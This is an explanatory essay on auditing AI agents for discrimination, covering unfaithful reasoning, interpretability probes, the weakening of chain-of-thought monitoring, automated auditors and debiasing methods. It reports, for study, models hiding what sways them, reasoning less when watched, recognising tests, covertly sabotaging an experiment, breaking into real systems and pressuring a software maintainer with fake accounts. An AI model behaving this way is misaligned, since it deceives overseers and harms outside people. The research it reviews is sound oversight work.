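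In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether models' explanations mention what changed their answers. They asked each multiple-choice question once without a hint and once with one, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Explanations that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that included it, so the omissions were not due to brevity.

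Both of those models date from early 2025, and models from that period did better on a different test. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. A model that argues for yes both times must have fitted its reasoning to its answer at least once. The paper found this pattern in 13% of pairs for the small model GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on, the same Claude model that did badly on the earlier test. Consistent answers rule out one kind of rationalisation, but a model can be consistent and still leave out a factor that swayed it.

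*Biases in the Blind Spot* examined models' decisions about people with a pipeline that reports a factor only if it shifts the decisions and the models' reasoning does not cite it as a reason. An auditor reading the explanations could therefore not have learned about the preferences the pipeline found for women and for Spanish speakers. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) found the same in a hiring experiment, where race affected the outcome but the reasoning never mentioned it.

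To check the pipeline, the researchers planted 40 biases in a loan-approval task by instructing the model to apply a strong criterion without mentioning it in its reasoning. The pipeline found 34 of them and correctly identified their direction. With only 40 cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 93%. It is probably lower for biases that nobody planted, which tend to be much weaker than those created by explicit instruction.

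These results suggest that when an agent's reasoning doesn't mention race, this is only weak evidence that the agent is fair. Suppose race affects an agent's decisions in 20% of the contexts where it works, and its reasoning reveals this in 25% of those contexts and never indicates bias where there is none. An auditor who reads the reasoning from one context and finds no mention of race should lower the probability of bias there from 20% to 16%. If the reasoning does say that an applicant's surname suggests a poor cultural fit, the auditor has found something important much faster than they would have with a statistical test.

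Reasoning text is more dependable when a model can't do the task without it. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) distinguishes text that carries out a computation from text that only rationalises an answer. A model planning a complicated fraud may have to write down the steps, but it can slightly prefer one name over another without writing any. Bias is therefore among the hardest problems to find by reading a model's reasoning.

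Models also need less written working than they used to. 凤凰网 reports that in AISI's tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without showing any working. The limit for all the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI as acknowledging "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in the same model. OpenAI also found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor is watching, so monitoring can reduce the reasoning available to check.

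Asking an agent how it behaves is no substitute for observing what it does. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked targets even in situations where it said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The justifications in its reasoning were often invalid, and models from other suppliers gave similar results. An employer would therefore learn very little about an agent's shortlists from its assurance, however thoughtful, that it treats all applicants equally.

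An auditor can test an agent's explanation in a way that someone cross-examining a manager cannot. In a 2005 experiment by Uhlmann and Cohen, people chose between a man and a woman for police chief, one with more formal education and the other with more experience on the street. They rated education as more important when the man had it. Each evaluator could defend their own choice, and the pattern showed only across the group. An auditor can look for this pattern in a single agent. If the agent rejects Jamal for lack of sales experience, the auditor can resubmit the same application many times under the name Brendan and see whether the lack of experience still counts against him.

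### Evidence from inside the model

Activations offer a way to look for something that a model never writes down. The usual tool is a linear probe, a small statistical model that predicts a property of the text from the activations. To build one for gender, the auditor runs several hundred résumés from men and women through the model, records the activations *h* for each, and fits a weight to every number:

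P(woman) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w·h is the weighted sum of the activations and *b* is a constant. A large model has thousands of activations at each position in the text, so a probe fitted to a few hundred résumés can match any set of labels perfectly, even random ones. Its accuracy is informative only when measured on résumés that were not used to fit it.

A successful probe shows that the model contains the information, but not that the model uses it. Chen and Xiao's models, for example, recognised applicants' backgrounds but scored them almost equally. To find out whether a model uses the information, the auditor has to change the activations along the direction the probe found and see whether the decision changes. A probe can also detect the wrong property. One trained to distinguish tests from real work might partly learn to distinguish one supplier's prose from another's, because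 style strongly affected the models' own judgments in Li and colleagues' study.

Probes answer only the questions that someone thought to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that has no such restriction. It consists of two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives a set of activations *h* and writes a description in ordinary language. The second copy receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt version *ĥ* as close as possible to the original:

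Error = ‖h − ĥ‖², where ĥ depends on the description alone

Leaving important information out of a description would make the activations harder to rebuild, so training should make the descriptions more informative, and in the researchers' tests it did. The descriptions included user traits that the context implied, such as gender and occupation. In Anthropic's pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions also revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so.

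A bias auditor could use such a tool to see whether a model has inferred an applicant's gender from an anonymised résumé, and at what point in the document. But the training only requires the descriptions to help the second copy, not to be true, and a fluent sentence can mix correct and invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies against other methods. In an audit of a deliberately misaligned model, automated investigators with the tool did better than those without it, which is good evidence that the descriptions are useful as leads.

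*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining how neural networks work and now concentrates on safety research that can produce results within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already runs product monitors built on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the primary line of defence. Anthropic has more experience with them than almost anyone, so a court or regulator should be wary of an audit that relies on them alone.

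Internal evidence can also reveal bias that a refusal hides. *Silenced Biases* (2025) points out that a model can pass a fairness test by declining to answer while keeping the biased association. When the researchers altered activations to make refusals less likely, Llama 3.1 8B picked out particular nationalities and political groups in answer to questions it would otherwise have avoided. Because this result comes from an altered model, the employer's agent may never act on the association, but auditors can look for it in tasks where the agent can't refuse, such as ranking ten applicants.

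Few auditors have the access these methods need, except to open models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained versions of their tool for several of those. This is hardly a problem for a fixed score with twenty inputs.

### Which evidence may erode

Much of this evidence depends on features of current models that their developers did not design for auditors. In *Loss of Oversight*, a report published by AISI in May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) asked how long those features are likely to last. They interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, universities and nonprofits, reviewed the literature, and identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. The report focuses on models that deceive or sabotage, but bias auditors rely on the same sources of evidence, some more than others.

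| Source of evidence | Assessment in *Loss of Oversight* | What a bias audit would lose with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | The most informative signal today, under significant pressure | Leads on factors nobody thought to test |
| Actions | A baseline that is not sufficient on its own | The decisions themselves, though these should remain visible |
| Tests | Increasingly at risk from models that recognise them and adjust | The link between test results and real decisions |
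| Memory stored as text | Could give way to formats that people cannot read | The ability to read an agent's notes on past hires |
| Internal activations | Promising, but not yet mature enough to replace the others | A check on what the model has inferred about an applicant |

A matched-application test needs only the decisions, so it would still work if auditors could no longer read an agent's reasoning. That would be a bigger problem for auditors of deception, since a deceptive act may look innocent until someone reads the plan behind it. Bias auditors should worry more about the agent recognizing a test, which affects the decisions they count, and about its memory. If an agent kept its notes as lists of numbers instead of sentences, an auditor could still copy them and rerun the agent with and without them, but couldn't read them to discover, for example, that they described every successful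 hire as a young man.

These are judgments about the future, and the experts disagreed on important points, including whether models that reason entirely in internal states will replace those that reason in text, and whether a model's misconduct in an artificial scenario is meaningful evidence of what it would do elsewhere. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the institute's summary of the report, says that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems, but warns that some losses could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track the relevant properties.

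Evidence from tests came seven months later. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind AISI's December post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude from tests of unreleased models that many of the properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers regularly publish a small set of indicators so that outsiders can follow the trend. For a bias auditor, the most useful addition would be how often a model doing ordinary work mentions that it might be in a test, because without that figure nobody can tell how much the 96% matters.

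## Auditing what agents do

Most of the tests described so far end in a single answer, such as a rating or a yes or no. An agent at work makes a series of smaller decisions before anyone sees a result: what to search for, which option to pick, when to ask the user for more information and what to write in its notes. A fixed scoring model makes none of these decisions, and *AgentFairBench* could not test them because its agents executed no tools.

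### How small differences add up

Suppose Emily and Lakisha use the same booking agent and send it the same message: "Book me a flight to Chicago for Thursday's meeting." Their calendars, budgets and past trips are identical, and both would like a nonstop flight. The agent could treat them differently at four points.

| Decision | For Emily | For Lakisha |
|---|---|---|
| What to search for | Nonstop flights | All flights, cheapest first |
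| Which option to pick | The nonstop at $240 | The nonstop at $240, after some hesitation over a $170 flight with a stop |
| When to ask for more | Books at once | Asks whether $240 is all right, and the fare sells out before she replies |
| What to remember | "Prefers nonstop flights" | "Took the cheaper flight with a stop" |

Each decision has an innocent explanation. An auditor who read only Lakisha's log would see a careful assistant trying to save her money.

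Now suppose the agent gets each of the three booking steps right (searching for a nonstop, picking it and booking it in time) 90% of the time for Emily and 85% of the time for Lakisha. If the steps are independent, their chances of flying nonstop are:

Emily: 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 72.9%

Lakisha: 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 61.4%

A five-point gap at each step has become 11.5 points. Gaps in opposite directions would partly cancel out, so an auditor can't tell from one step how large the final gap will be.

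The gap then persists through the agent's notes. Suppose the agent records what kind of flight each woman took and, on her next trip, books the same kind nine times out of ten. Even if it otherwise treats them identically from then on, the gap on the second trip is 9.2 points. An auditor who started with the second trip and gave both users the same notes would find no gap.

Testing the whole chain can also take fewer runs than testing one step. Young and Matthews's formula gives about 260 pairs to detect the 11.5-point gap in the final bookings and about 680 to detect the five-point gap at one step. But each of the 260 pairs is two complete bookings, and the result doesn't show which step caused the gap.

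### Airfares for rich and poor users

Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, ran a similar test with wealth in place of race. They invented 32 users, all named Alex, covering every combination of five two-way traits, such as rich or in financial trouble. Each Alex made the same request, for example for a flight from Denver to Chicago. The agent could consult a profile or an email inbox, and then recommended five options from a fixed list of 200. The measure was:

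Gap = average price recommended to wealthy users − average price recommended to poorer users

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users in every domain that gave usable results. When the models had full access to the user's profile, the price gap for flights was $92 for GPT-5.5 and $198 for Claude Opus 4.8.

Some of this may be good service, since wealthy users may prefer a better seat, but that doesn't explain a price gap when the user asks for the cheapest flight. Given that request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones, though the gap shrank to about $20 for GPT-5 and Opus 4.8. The responses rarely included any statement that something besides price had affected the recommendation.

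Records of what the agents looked up helped show that much of the gap depended on what an agent chose to read before it compared any flights. When the agents could see only the subject lines of emails, no model had a significant gap. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could open just two emails, it opened the two about money in 97% of trials, and the gap was $175. With the whole inbox available, the gap was $91.

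GPT-5-nano and the small open model Qwen3.5-2B both had flight gaps of under $15, but for different reasons. GPT-5-nano looked up the financial details and hardly used them, whereas Qwen3.5-2B looked them up in only 30% of trials. An auditor who checked only the recommendations would have judged the two models equally safe. But Qwen3.5-2B might well behave differently if its owner put those details in the prompt.

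Withholding the financial details nearly closed the gap for flights, but withholding employment details raised GPT-5.5's gap for health insurance from $122 to $171 a month. An employer therefore can't assume that removing a particular sensitive item makes an agent fairer.

The study measured recommendations to invented users, each making one request to an agent with no memory of earlier requests. The results show that a difference can arise before the final choice, but not how much it grows over months of use.

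### An atlas of everyday decisions

People might give agents many tasks besides booking flights and choosing insurance. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for bias in everyday tasks, from ordering lunch to answering the census.

Their method comes from Li, Shirado and Das (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*. A model writes a short persona for a member of some group, then plays that person and chooses between two actions. Li and his co-authors tested six models on four scenarios, such as whether to evacuate before a possible flood, with 100 personas for each group. They measured:

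Disparity = highest group's choice rate − lowest group's choice rate

The study also asked the models directly which group would be most likely to make each choice, with "unknown" allowed as an answer. More advanced models showed less bias in these direct answers but more in the role-played choices. The differences between groups were generally in the same direction as in studies of real people, but much larger.

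Alexander and colleagues took their activities from the American Time Use Survey, which classifies how people in the United States spend their days. They paired 268 activities with three traits (race, gender identity and political ideology), making 804 pairings, and then searched for cases as follows:

1. GPT-5.4 wrote a scenario for the pairing with two reasonable options and no hint of the trait.
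2. About a third of the personas made the choice. If the disparity was below 12 points, the researchers dropped the scenario.
3. Otherwise they ran it with 20 personas per group and kept it if the disparity was significant at the 5% level.
4. If a scenario failed, GPT-5.4 received the result and wrote a different one, for up to three attempts.
5. Two researchers screened the significant cases and removed 29 that gave away the trait or did not make sense.

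This left 506 cases, covering all 17 areas of activity in the survey. In one, a person with a spreading rash could book a slot in an app or call a nearby clinic. Ninety percent of the Asian personas chose the app, but none of the Native American or Pacific Islander personas did. In the census case, 25% of the very conservative personas responded online, compared with every persona in the other four political groups. In almost half of the cases, at least one group was unanimous.

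The atlas does not measure how often agents are biased. Its procedure was built to find disparities and kept trying when it failed, so finding them in 506 of 804 pairings does not mean that agents are biased in 63% of everyday decisions. If the groups had not differed at all, three attempts at the 5% level would still have flagged up to 14% of the pairings, or about 115. Since 506 is far more than that, most of the cases probably reflect real differences between the personas.

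The sizes of the disparities also need careful interpretation, because each is the gap between the highest and lowest group rates. With six racial groups of 20 personas each and two equally likely options, that gap would be about 28 percentage points on average through chance alone. The significance test allows for this chance variation, which is still included in the raw disparity.

Another difficulty is that predicting what a Native American patient would do is a different task from evaluating her job application. The prompt for writing a persona also asked how that person would approach the dilemma in the scenario, so much of the stereotyping may already be in the persona before the model makes a choice. When Alexander and colleagues repeated 306 cases on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, the groups came out in a broadly similar order more than 90% of the time. But both models used the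 personas that GPT-5.4 had written, so this is weak evidence that they have the same stereotypes.

The atlas is more relevant to personal agents, which have to guess what their users want. Alexander and colleagues describe an agent that assumes a Native American user prefers informal contact. It might phone a clinic instead of booking online, text a plumber instead of requesting a written estimate, and speak to a police officer instead of opening a case. Each choice is reasonable, but together they leave the user with fewer records to support a refund request or an appeal.

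Someone still has to decide which of the 506 cases deserve attention. The researchers showed 500 American adults pairs of cases and asked which should have priority for a bias review, collecting 8,010 choices. When several people saw the same pair, they agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance. Overall, though, people favoured cases with high stakes and cases in which a whole group acted alike. The size of the disparity affected their choices only for political ideology.

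Participants sometimes overlooked a stereotype because they believed it. In one case, a stranger was trying the front door, and 80% of the female personas set off a siren, compared with 15% of the male ones. One participant objected that this made women look scared, while another thought it was just what a woman would do. A crowd can therefore help an auditor set priorities, but a case given low priority may still be harmful.

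### Automated auditors

A behaviour audit looks for unwanted conduct of any kind, such as deception or sabotage. Because agents act over many steps, researchers often have other language models run these audits. With the open-source tool Petri, a researcher writes a scenario and an auditor model acts it out. The auditor plays the user and invents the results of the agent's tool calls, so the agent can open files and send messages without affecting real systems. If the agent refuses to go on, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript.

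*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants at an AI company. On its own, Petri's auditor could invent implausible tools and obviously fake results, so the team imitated the tools and instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On ordinary tasks, even the best model identified the simulated session only 62% of the time when shown it beside a real one. The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise as tests.

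The judge flagged a small number of transcripts as sabotage. The researchers read a sample of these, and every one was a false alarm, usually because the agent had given sensible reasons for a less than ideal choice.

The auditor, which was instructed to find misalignment, also distorted some of the tests by making harmless tasks more worrying than the researchers had intended. For example, it turned a request to improve a model's mathematics into a request to teach models to solve pupils' homework instead of tutoring them. The agents sometimes refused the altered request. The results of such an audit can reflect the auditor's provocation as much as the agent's normal behaviour.

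Auditors even have to decide how to count the results. If an agent misbehaves in one of three branches of a conversation, but not in the last, its misbehavior rate is 100% when misbehavior in any branch counts, 33% when the branches are averaged, and zero when only the last branch counts. Souly and colleagues reported the three measures separately.

False alarms are a particular problem when misconduct is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 transcripts contain misconduct, and the judge flags 90% of those but also 5% of the rest. It will flag 9 transcripts that contain misconduct and about 50 that don't, so roughly 85% of its flags will be false alarms.

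A bias auditor is comparing two groups, which changes the effect of these errors. If the judge is equally accurate for both groups, then:

Measured gap = (share of misconduct caught − false alarm rate) × true gap

In the example, the judge would measure 85% of the true gap, an error an auditor could tolerate. But if its false alarm rate is 5% for one group and 8% for the other, it will show a gap of about three points where there is none. The rates could easily differ this way when users write in different dialects, since language models rate African American English as less professional.

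In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) use such audits to look for failures. In one of their Petri scenarios, an agent at an AI company objected to an experiment it was supposed to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, while ten of the other models never did. The researchers warn against ranking models by these rates because they developed the scenario by testing it on some of the models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their error bars also don't account for mistakes by the judge, GPT-5.5.

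Twenty runs can show that an agent is capable of sabotage, because one clear transcript is enough, but they are far too few to measure discrimination. With 20 matched pairs and favorable decision rates near 50%, an auditor could reliably detect only gaps of about 44 percentage points or more.

An automated auditor also writes its messages as it goes, so the conversations in which it plays Emily and Lakisha would soon differ in more than the name. Its own stereotypes might lead it to write different messages for the two. A matched test would have to fix the user's messages in advance, or at least have people who don't know which group each user belongs to compare the auditor's messages.

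### When the parts pass and the whole fails

Firms can also divide a task among several agents. One might search for candidates, another summarise their applications and a third rank them. Two lines of research suggest that auditing each agent separately would not be enough.

Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, had groups of three models discuss whether a person was a credit risk or earned more than $50,000 a year. They built 20 such groups from ten models. In three examples from the income task, the difference in accuracy between men and women, in percentage points, was:

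| Models | Each model alone | After discussion, in two formats |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 10.9, 10.8, 11.5 | 13.3, 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 9.5, 10.8, 10.9 | 9.2, 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.9, 15.8, 8.0 | 8.0, 9.9 |

Discussion made the first group worse than any of its members and the second better than any of its members. Across all the groups, discussion typically improved this measure slightly, by 3% for income and 8% for credit. But in the worst 5% of comparisons, the gap grew by at least 38% for income and 45% for credit.

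The evidence that discussion itself creates bias is weaker than it looks from these figures. The income test used 488 people, so each gap has a standard error of about four points. Comparisons between systems are more precise than that because every system judged the same people, but a two-point change could still be chance. Small changes also become large percentages when the original gap was close to zero. Even so, an auditor could not use these results to predict how biased a group of agents will be from its members' scores.

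Evidence about safety supports the same conclusion. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 consulting and software tasks. The teams were better at meeting business goals but worse at following ethical rules, partly because agents working on a narrow part of a problem overlooked constraints that applied to the whole problem.

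Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In one task, a single agent or a team of nine built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because catching 95% of the cases in the test data would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The task therefore tested which goal the agent or team would sacrifice.

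Teams gave up far more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team's program than for a single agent's. The difference was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about one point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest difference of the five models, at three points. An auditor therefore couldn't have predicted a team's behaviour from how the same model behaved as a single agent, or from how a team behaved on another task.

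The researchers attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice the missed patients and try to fix the problem. On average across the models, the share of cases caught was 24 points higher for single agents than for teams. After the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours, the difference fell to four points. But the model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which may have made it more likely to label agents in the bad runs as negligent. The explanation also fitted the news task less well.

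Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable fix was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety and to give the team written safety requirements.

None of these experiments measured discrimination, but a gap between groups in the final shortlist is the sort of problem that no single agent in a hiring team would be responsible for. Human organisations have the same weakness, but Srinivasan and colleagues could run most of their teams about 30 times and change one feature of the organisation at a time, which nobody could do with a personnel department.

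### Logs and replay

Agents usually leave a record of what they read, searched for and did. An auditor can use it to look for problems that nobody suspected at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic had overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, first filtering for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts this flagged. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

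No investigator could search a company's human decisions on that scale. But the search depended on knowing which records existed and on a visible sign, such as a web address. Discrimination rarely leaves such a sign, so the auditor usually has to run the agent again with a different name.

UK AISI's investigation of the July 2026 incident shows how a replay can work. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test in which the agents had open internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 of 43 Claude Mythos 5 runs included unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and set up fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, though no real-world harm resulted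 (AISI, 2026).

In Järviniemi and colleagues' simulated version, the model couldn't contact anyone outside, and the researchers could question it about what the test allowed. They advise evaluators to treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model reasons that its surroundings are simulated. A bias auditor could apply the same rule to an agent that treats applicants unequally while saying they are probably fictional.

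Replay can also locate the source of a gap. In the booking example, an auditor could save the results of Emily's search, copy the agent at that moment, change the name to Lakisha and let it continue. The final gap then splits into two parts:

Gap from picking and booking = 0.90 × (0.90² − 0.85²) = 7.9 points

Gap from searching = (0.90 − 0.85) × 0.85² = 3.6 points

Together they make up the full 11.5 points. Starting from Lakisha's search results would divide the total slightly differently. The auditor could test the agent's notes in the same way, by giving both users a blank file or by swapping their files. A human travel agent can't forget Emily and start again from the same search results.

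During a replay, the auditor has to block real bookings and messages, and still has to average results over many runs. A recording of the original tool results covers only the searches the agent made the first time. If the agent searches for something else in the run with Lakisha's name, the auditor needs a saved copy of everything it could have found, like the fixed list of 200 flights that Priyanshu and colleagues used. Otherwise a model has to generate the missing results, and the generated results may differ between the two users.

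## Correcting bias by instruction or by editing internal representations

An employer who finds a gap in an agent's decisions can try a correction within minutes by adding a sentence to the prompt telling the model not to discriminate. This doesn't require access to the model's weights, and it worked well in early tests.

### Telling the model not to discriminate

Tamkin and colleagues tried ten such additions on the questions on which Claude 2.0 had favoured women and minorities. In one, they told the model that discrimination was illegal. In another, they explained that the profile included protected characteristics only because of a technical quirk, and asked the model to decide as if those characteristics had been removed. They measured bias in log odds, where a score of 1 means that a 50% chance of approval rises to 73%. These two instructions cut the average score to about 0.15, equivalent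 to a rise from 50% to about 54%.

A model could also reach a score of zero by giving everyone the same answer, so the team compared its decisions with and without the instructions and found a correlation of about 0.92. Other models did much worse on this check. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) tested similar instructions on two small open models. The racial disparity in hiring decisions by Google's Gemma 2B more than doubled when the model was simply asked not to discriminate. Stronger wording brought the disparity to zero, but only because the model then rejected every applicant.

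An instruction can change the decisions even when the correlation is high, since all the answers could become more favourable together. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) used a stricter standard, measuring how far a model's answers were from those it gave when race and gender were removed. The study adapted 65 scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues' dataset and put each one to GPT-4.1 and a small open model, with and without this information. When race and gender were stated, GPT-4.1's answers differed from its blinded answers by an average of 3.85 in log odds. Telling it not to discriminate narrowed the gaps between groups, which an auditor who compared only the groups would have recorded as an improvement, but increased the distance from the blinded answers to 4.85. Asking what it would have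 decided without knowing the person's race and gender increased that distance to 9.24.

Research on hindsight bias shows that people are also bad at ignoring what they know. But a model can consult a copy of itself that never received the information. When Christian and Mazor gave two models a blinded copy's answer, both usually adopted it, and the differences between groups were no longer significant. The researchers had written the redacted scenarios themselves. When GPT-4.1 was told to ignore race and gender and wrote its own redacted versions, it left gendered pronouns in a third of them. A blinded copy would also still receive the hobbies and languages that models can use to identify an applicant's background.

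### Adding the details of a real vacancy

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether anti-bias instructions still work when the prompt looks more like one an employer would write. They took up to 120 real résumés for information technology jobs, added names and pronouns that suggested a Black or white man or woman, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions:

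1. A reminder that discrimination is illegal.
2. A longer warning, taken from Tamkin and colleagues, against favouring or penalising any group.
3. A request to check the assessment for hidden assumptions.
4. Several paragraphs on fairness, including a warning that models can favour one group with good intentions.

In the simple setting, the prompt contained little else, and the average racial gap was two percentage points or less for all seven models. The realistic setting added a company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the gap rose to between 6.6 and 8.9 points for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, and to almost 12 points for the open model Mistral Small 24B. The gaps favoured Black applicants, and smaller gender gaps favoured women. Deleting the passages on diversity from Meta's description made little difference. A description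 of the software company Palantir produced gaps in the same direction.

These figures average the four instructions, which differed widely in effect. With Mistral, the gap was 4.1 points under the warning from Tamkin and colleagues and 13 to 15 points under the other three. With Gemini, the same warning left a gap of 10.8 points, about twice the gap under the request to check for hidden assumptions. An employer therefore can't rely on an instruction just because it worked on another model.

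Gemini's racial gap fell from 8.4 points to almost nothing when the prompt required a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer. Adding an instruction to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10% brought the gap back to about 7 points.

Differences in Gemini's interview rate may partly explain this result, which Karvonen and Marks treat as an unpredictable interaction between parts of the prompt. In their tables, Gemini chose 49% of applicants for interview without reasoning, 87% with reasoning, and 47% once the top-10% rule was added. A small advantage matters most to borderline applicants, and few applicants are borderline when the model interviews 87% of them. If a Black-sounding name multiplied the odds of an interview by the same factor in both settings, the higher interview rate alone would shrink the gap from 8.4 points to about 3.3. Reasoning may have removed the rest. An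 auditor should therefore test an agent at the selectivity the employer will use, especially if the agent has to choose ten people from 200.

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and none of the model's written explanations mentioned either. In one pair, the model accepted Tamika Williams and rejected Todd Baker, who had the same record. In both explanations, it praised the applicant's technical experience and criticised the résumé's format and the lack of private-sector work. Some of the 63 decisions might have changed in an identical rerun, but random variation would not produce the overall advantage of 10 to 11 points for Black and female applicants.

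### Why instructions may leave the bias in place

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, asked whether a model's built-in biases persist after someone adapts it with a prompt. They gave four open models sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, and had each model choose which worker the pronoun referred to. For each of 40 occupations, they calculated how much more often a model chose it when the pronoun was male. They calculated this first from the model's raw next-word probabilities, then from its answers to a prompt that posed the question. The correlation between the two sets of biases was at least 0.94 in every model.

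They then tried several published debiasing prompts. The best one first asked the question with neutral placeholders, then restored the original words. With Llama 3 8B, it cut the average bias from about 28% to 6% and lowered the correlation to 0.69. In the other three models, the correlation stayed between 0.88 and 0.95. Asking Llama to reconsider its answer slightly increased the bias.

A correlation can show that the pattern of bias persists, but not whether its size changes, so a prompt that halved the bias for every occupation would leave the correlation at 1. Resolving pronouns is also a very different task from choosing employees. Still, the study's results, like those of Karvonen and Marks, indicate that a prompt's success on one model or task is poor evidence that it will work on another. In a preliminary experiment, Sivakumar and colleagues partly reduced the bias by adjusting a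 few internal components of the model, which suggests another way to correct it.

### Moving activations to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks also edited the models' activations so that later steps of the calculation could no longer rely on the usual signs of race and gender. Their method, affine concept editing, has four steps for each trait.

1. Run the model on short synthetic texts about people from two groups, such as Black and white people. At each layer of the model, average the activations for each group to get *r*₁ and *r*₂.

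2. Take the difference between the averages, and divide each number in it by that activation's standard deviation, so that a few very large activations don't dominate:

   d = (r₁ − r₂) ÷ σ

   Then shrink or stretch *d* to length 1. The result, *u*, is the direction in which the groups differ.

3. Find the point halfway between the groups along that direction:

   b = ½ × (r₁·u + r₂·u)

4. When the model processes a real application, move every activation *v* to that point:

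   v′ = v − (v·u − b) × u

Here v·u is the position of *v* along the direction. If we ignore the standard deviations and use activations of only two numbers, with group averages of (6, 8) and (0, 0), the direction is (0.6, 0.8). The groups' positions along it are 10 and 0, and the midpoint is 5. An applicant with activation (5, 5) has position 7, which is 2 too far towards the first group. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) gives (3.8, 3.4), whose position is 5. This correction moves every applicant to position 5 and leaves the part of the activations at right angles to the direction unchanged.

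The choice of the midpoint matters. In preliminary tests, setting the position to zero instead left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

Karvonen and Marks applied the edit to four open models, at every layer and every word fragment, and kept the anti-bias instructions in the prompt. The table shows the results with Meta's company description. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to check whether the edit had damaged the models.

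| Model | Racial gap before | Racial gap after | Interview rate before and after | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 points | 0.6 points | 39.7%, 32.9% | −0.10 points |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 points | 0.5 points | 79.6%, 79.3% | −0.48 points |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.9 points | 0.5 points | 83.1%, 86.7% | −1.11 points |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 points | 0.2 points | 53.5%, 67.0% | −3.71 points |

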